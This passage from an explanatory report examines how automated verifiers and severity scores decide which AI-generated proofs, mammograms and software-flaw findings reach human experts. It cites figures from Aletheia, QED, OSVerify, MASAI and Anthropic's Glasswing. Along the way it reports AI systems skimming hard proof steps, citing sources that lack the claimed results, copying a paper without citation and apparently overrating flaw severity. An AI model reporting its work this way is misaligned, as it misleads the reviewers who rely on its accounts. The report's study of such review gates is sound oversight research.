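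Evidence for limiting workload is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect of rarity. If wandering attention causes many of the misses, shorter sessions might help more. US airport officers have worked at the X-ray screen for at most 30 minutes at a time, but the origin of that limit is unclear, and the right limit for reading code or medical reports could be quite different. Sending fewer cases would give reviewers more time for each one. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had only three to ten minutes, and the study didn't test whether they would have found the faults they missed if they'd had an hour.

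## What have such gates done where they are in use?

Mathematicians, hospitals and software companies use scores to decide what experts read. Their published records describe in some detail the outputs that reached people, but mostly leave out the rest.

### Open problems in mathematics

Thomas Bloom's public database collects unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that their team couldn't have checked an answer to every problem, so they used the agent's own verifier to filter the answers. The verifier passed 212 of them.

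Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then quickly cut the 212 answers to 27, accepting that fast judgements might be less reliable. Specialists studied those 27. The team gave 200 answers a definite grade. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 12 of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

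The remaining 50 correct answers were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem. Often the agent had chosen a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the database's definitions. In other cases the database had left out a condition, or Erdős had misstated the problem in the original paper. Like Lean, a verifier that checks only whether a proof is valid can't catch these errors.

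The verifier also couldn't detect whether a result was new. Nine of the 13 solutions were already in published work, and finding this out took the team longer than checking the proofs. The team once believed nine solutions were new, but further searches reduced the number to four.

Even the experts' grades were sometimes uncertain. Five mathematicians graded the original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it for calling an important step "standard" without proving it. They still disagreed after discussing the solution.

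Aletheia had looked much more reliable on easier problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how one part of the agent writes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. The agent can therefore finish without giving an answer, and its accuracy on the problems it does answer shows how often the checker's approvals are correct.

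| Problems | Share that Aletheia answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| PhD-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 (30%) | 31.5% technically correct, 6.5% on the intended question |

(The Erdős runs used a slightly different version of the underlying model.)

Most of this drop could have happened without the checker getting any worse, simply because fewer of the solutions it checked were right. Suppose it passes 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all solutions are right, it passes 55% of them, and 82% of those are right. If only a tenth are right, it passes 27%, and 33% of those are right. These figures are close to the last two rows of the table. A developer who had tested Aletheia only on exercises would have expected a much larger share of the Erdős solutions that passed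 to be right.

Other explanations fit equally well, because nobody knows how many correct solutions the checker rejected. Feng and colleagues trace only the 212 answers that passed. Aletheia often reports failure, so some of the other 488 problems may have had no finished proof to check. But if 2% of the 488 had a technically correct solution, the gate rejected about 10 correct solutions and passed 63, a false-rejection rate of 14%. If 10% did, it rejected about 49, and the rate was 44%.

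A small audit would have narrowed this range. If the team had read 60 of the 488 at random and found none correct, they could have said with 95% confidence that the gate had lost at most 22 correct solutions. They would have had to read a little over a quarter more answers than they did.

### A verifier that accepts very little

A second mathematical system, QED, had a much better record. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran it on 18 research projects with no known solution, which came from seven experts or groups of experts. In the runs that used GPT-5.5 as the verifier, QED wrote 214 candidate proofs and passed 17, all of which the experts accepted.

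QED's verifier runs separately from its prover and receives only the problem and the finished proof. It first compares, word by word, the claim in the proof with the original problem, because models sometimes make a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving a special case. It then looks up each citation to confirm that the source exists and contains the exact result, and checks that the proof's parts together prove the whole claim. Only proofs that pass these tests get a line-by-line check. The prover must also mark the hardest original steps and spell them out in full, and the verifier rejects words such as "clearly" in those passages.

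An and colleagues added these rules after earlier attempts failed. When the same model wrote and checked proofs, even in separate calls, it often missed subtle flaws in its own work.

The contrast with Aletheia is suggestive, but the two tests differ in other ways. QED used newer models, and its problems came from experts who knew exactly what they were asking. The sample is also small. Even if the 17 proofs were independent, up to 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts could be wrong, at 95% confidence. QED fully solved only five of the 18 projects, so several of the 17 proofs probably address the same problems, which further weakens the evidence.

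For shortlisting, the 197 rejected proofs matter more. An and colleagues report experts' verdicts on the 17 accepted proofs from these runs, but not on the rejected ones. If 5% of the rejected proofs were valid, the gate rejected about 10 valid proofs, more than a third of all the valid ones. Experts' time is again the obstacle, as An and colleagues asked for at most one expert assessment per problem outside probability to avoid overburdening the experts.

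### How OSVerify sorts proofs

OSVerify, a method Nie and colleagues propose, limits this kind of loss. It separates finding possible errors from deciding whether they matter, two jobs that a judge usually does together.

A model splits the proof in two, then splits each half in two. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces, counting the whole proof, the halves and the quarters. For each piece, the model gets the problem and the full proof and lists anything in that piece that might make the proof invalid.

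A validator, also a language model, then receives one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the proof, and does this 16 times. If 12 of the 16 verdicts are "substantial", the error scores 0.75. The proof's own score is the score of its worst error:

s = max p(e), taken over all the proposed errors e

Here p(e) is the share of "substantial" verdicts on error e. A proof with no proposed errors scores 0. The gate rejects a proof if its score s reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold so that the gate rejects no more than a chosen share of valid proofs, such as 5%.

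Splitting the work this way helps because checking one proposed error is easier than searching a whole proof for errors. On a set of research problems, the same model had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

Judging a proof by its worst error can also lead to valid proofs being rejected, for the same reason that the best of many scores is usually too high. If the validator wrongly confirms 2% of imaginary errors, a valid proof with ten of them has an 18% chance of being rejected. A more thorough search for errors therefore needs a stricter validator or a higher threshold.

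Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of proofs with known verdicts and compared it with a vote among 16 judgements of the whole proof. They used weaker models to imitate problems beyond a model's own ability. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected while losing at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
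| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Across the three sets, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs people would have to read by an average of 46% compared with voting. Training the validator raised the reduction to 57%. Extra computation doesn't explain the difference, since 64 votes worked no better than 16.

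Part of the gain from training may have come from learning an easier task than checking proofs. In Putnam100, the valid proofs are official solutions written by people, and the invalid ones all come from AI models. A validator trained on similar material could learn to tell human writing from AI writing, much as a translation metric can learn which system wrote a translation. Training brought no gain on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote both kinds of proof. Nie and colleagues explain this differently, saying that the untrained validator had already caught nearly all the errors that the first step proposed.

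### Setting OSVerify's threshold

The 46% and 57% reductions also depend on a threshold that nobody could have chosen in advance, because Nie and colleagues set it using the same proofs on which they measured the results. They say that their main experiments leave the calibration problem aside. There were also few valid proofs. A 5% limit allowed the gate to wrongly reject two of the 50 in Putnam100 and one of the 35 in FirstProof-Eval. Rejecting one in 35 is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 13%, even before allowing for how the threshold was chosen.

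In an appendix, they chose the threshold for one set using a separate group of 100 valid Putnam proofs. They wanted a threshold that would, with 90% confidence, reject at most 5% of future valid proofs, which meant it could reject at most one of the 100. On new problems, OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs and 45 of 58 invalid ones. Voting could meet the requirement only by passing every proof, so it rejected none.

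This is good evidence that the method can work with a threshold set in advance, as long as future proofs resemble the calibration proofs. A research team would find that condition harder to meet. All 100 calibration proofs were solutions to competition problems, whereas the team's valid proofs would be rare, concern new problems, and be written mostly by AI.

The verdicts used for testing can also be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 proofs experts had marked valid were invalid.

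OSVerify has also checked current research, finding mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it was given, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions remained valid after corrections. A gate that discarded every paper with a confirmed mistake would have discarded all 11. The shortlist therefore depends heavily on how the validator separates substantial errors from repairable ones.

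In another test, OSVerify checked an AI system's attempts to prove open statements in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking several areas of mathematics. It passed proofs of three statements, which experts then confirmed. This shows that the gate can let important results through, but not how many valid proofs it rejected first.

### What referees find when no gate intervenes

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, avoided this uncertainty by having experts grade everything. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten problems to four systems. Each system had to answer every problem. A technical fault removed one of the 40 solutions, and the other 39 went to about 30 expert referees. At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it.

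Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions. On one geometry problem, no system made substantial progress, though all four submitted a solution. Most of another solution was an attempt to prove something false.

The referees' comments suggest which faults a gate would have to catch. Solutions often gave the routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". Some cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. One proof relied on two results it attributed to earlier papers, but neither seemed to be in those papers, and one was false.

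Three of the systems were more elaborate programs built around commercial models. They tried to check citations before submitting, but the problems still got through. Several solutions to one problem followed a published paper so closely that they reused its terms and even its labels, without citing it. Some of these solutions would probably have scored well on a measure of detail and fluency, since most of each one was careful and correct.

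### Breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a gate that sets how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. For half of the roughly 106,000 women in the trial, an AI system first gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on the higher-scored scans.

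In the MASAI mammography trial, radiologists using the AI system detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*). Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, according to a report on the trial by ecancer (2026). That works out at about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two.

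The trial's results are much less affected by verification bias than those of the studies of proofs, because a missed cancer usually comes to light. Doctors recorded the cancers that women developed between screenings, whatever score their scans had received. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

So the trial is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, and weaker evidence of a decrease. The share of cancers detected at screening can rise because screening finds more of them, even if just as many appear later. The design also can't separate the effect of the gate from that of the marks on the scans, which may have helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have overlooked.

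At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial's results may not apply to exception review, in which nobody would read the lowest-scored scans. Exception review would have missed any cancer that a single radiologist found on one of those scans, until symptoms appeared or the next screening came round. A hospital considering exception review would need to count those cancers first. That count might be too low, because a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully.

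### Software flaws

AI tools now find possible security flaws in software much faster than people can check them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding would have cost $128,000.

The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing uses Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software. Claude rates the severity of each possible flaw when it first analyses it, before any outside review, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Six security firms then try to reproduce the flaws, rate them again, and write reports for the software's maintainers. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity flaws and publishes running totals (Anthropic,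 2026).

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

This works like shortlisting, except that low-rated candidates wait instead of being discarded. About 28,000 candidates had reached neither an outside firm nor a maintainer, and the queue was growing. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, about 6,000 of them reviewed. Less than a month later, there were several thousand more candidates, but firms had reviewed only a few hundred more.

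While a flaw waits in the queue, someone else may find it first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. In those cases the delay only wasted effort, but an attacker could also be the first to find a waiting flaw.

### Which flaws get a high rating

Human reviewers have found that many flaws are real but less serious than Claude rated them. By May, Claude had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidate flaws as high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly at outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as valid, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

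Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings for flaws that both had rated. Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, and maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity, whose employer, VulnCheck, sells help with ranking flaws, concludes that Claude overestimates severity. That may be right, but if the flaws people selected for a second rating were mainly ones Claude had rated highly, a gap like this would appear even if Claude's ratings were accurate on average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

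The same selection hides the opposite error, a serious flaw with a low rating. Anthropic's May figures don't show how many of the other 16,817 candidates were actually high or critical in severity. If the 62.4% rate held for all 6,202 highly rated candidates, about 3,900 of them were serious. If 5% of the others were also serious, they would add about 840, almost a fifth of all the serious flaws.

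The outside firms could check this by reviewing a random 300 of those 16,817 candidates, which is about 5% as many reviews as they had completed by November. If they found nothing serious, the upper limit on the number of serious candidates would be about 170.

The totals are hard to interpret. Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, and about 1,650 marked as duplicates. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of each other. Its 94.2% rate of valid findings still includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

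### What a maintainer found

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service which scans open-source projects that sign up. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on 45 findings from the service. Five were security vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

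Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real faults in the code, so much of the gap between 5 out of 45 (11%) and Anthropic's 94% probably comes from disagreement about which faults count as vulnerabilities. The outside firms may confirm a flaw that a project doesn't try to defend against, while curl's maintainers apply their own rules about what an attacker could realistically do.

Similarly, 63 solutions to the Erdős problems were technically correct, but only 13 answered the intended question. In both cases, the AI system was better at technical correctness than at judging what mattered to the people who knew the problem. In his slides, Stenberg also describes AI tools in general as great at finding bugs but weak at understanding security context.

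One project can't settle how good the ratings are. Many people and tools have already searched curl's code, so undiscovered vulnerabilities may be rarer there than elsewhere. Still, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers announced an early October release to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one significant flaw.

Curl's maintainers have also worked without a gate. In 2025 they read all 809 possible issues that two other AI tools had reported, and about 15% were real problems, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Because they read every report, they could count both the real problems and the false alarms. A complete set of verdicts like this would let a developer test a severity cut-off before relying on it.

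Few teams have time to read everything. Casey Ellis helped build the review queues at Bugcrowd, a company that handles reports of security flaws. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) explains that the builders never wanted to dismiss a real vulnerability, so they had a skilled person review every plausible report. This worked while plausible but wrong reports were rare, but Ellis now describes the queues as overloaded. Ellis also relays figures from a talk about Microsoft, which receives around 10,000 reports a month. About 24% of them describe nothing that needs fixing, down from a peak of 42%, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that for each one. At that rate, Microsoft's engineers spend at least 2,400 hours a month on such reports.

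Some companies have responded by limiting reports written with AI or from people with little track record. Ellis accepts this as a temporary measure but opposes it in the long run, because a real vulnerability is a risk whoever reports it. A rule based on the sender would also be a gate, and companies using it would never learn which real flaws it had kept out.
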